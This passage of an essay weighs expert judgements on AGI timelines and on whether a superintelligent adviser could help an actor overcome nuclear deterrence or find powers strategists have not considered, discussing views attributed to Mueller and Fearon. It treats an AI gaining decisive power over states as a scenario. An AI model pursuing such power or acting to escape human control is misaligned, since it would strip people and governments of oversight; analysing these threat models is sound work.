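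No expert has seen a superintelligent adviser, and long-range political forecasts have a poor record even on familiar subjects. Good forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. His judgement about absorption is based on long experience of how organisations change, and it is more relevant than his AGI date to an actor that has to work through people.

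Some of Fearon's claims are also better supported than others. Nuclear strategists have studied for decades what a disarming strike requires, and the damage that four surviving weapons could do doesn't depend on how good the attacker's advice was. Strategists know much less about what a superintelligence might find that none of them has considered. Fearon objects that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may assume AGI has any power that physics allows. That is a good reason for governments not to plan around hypothetical powers, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would lack them.
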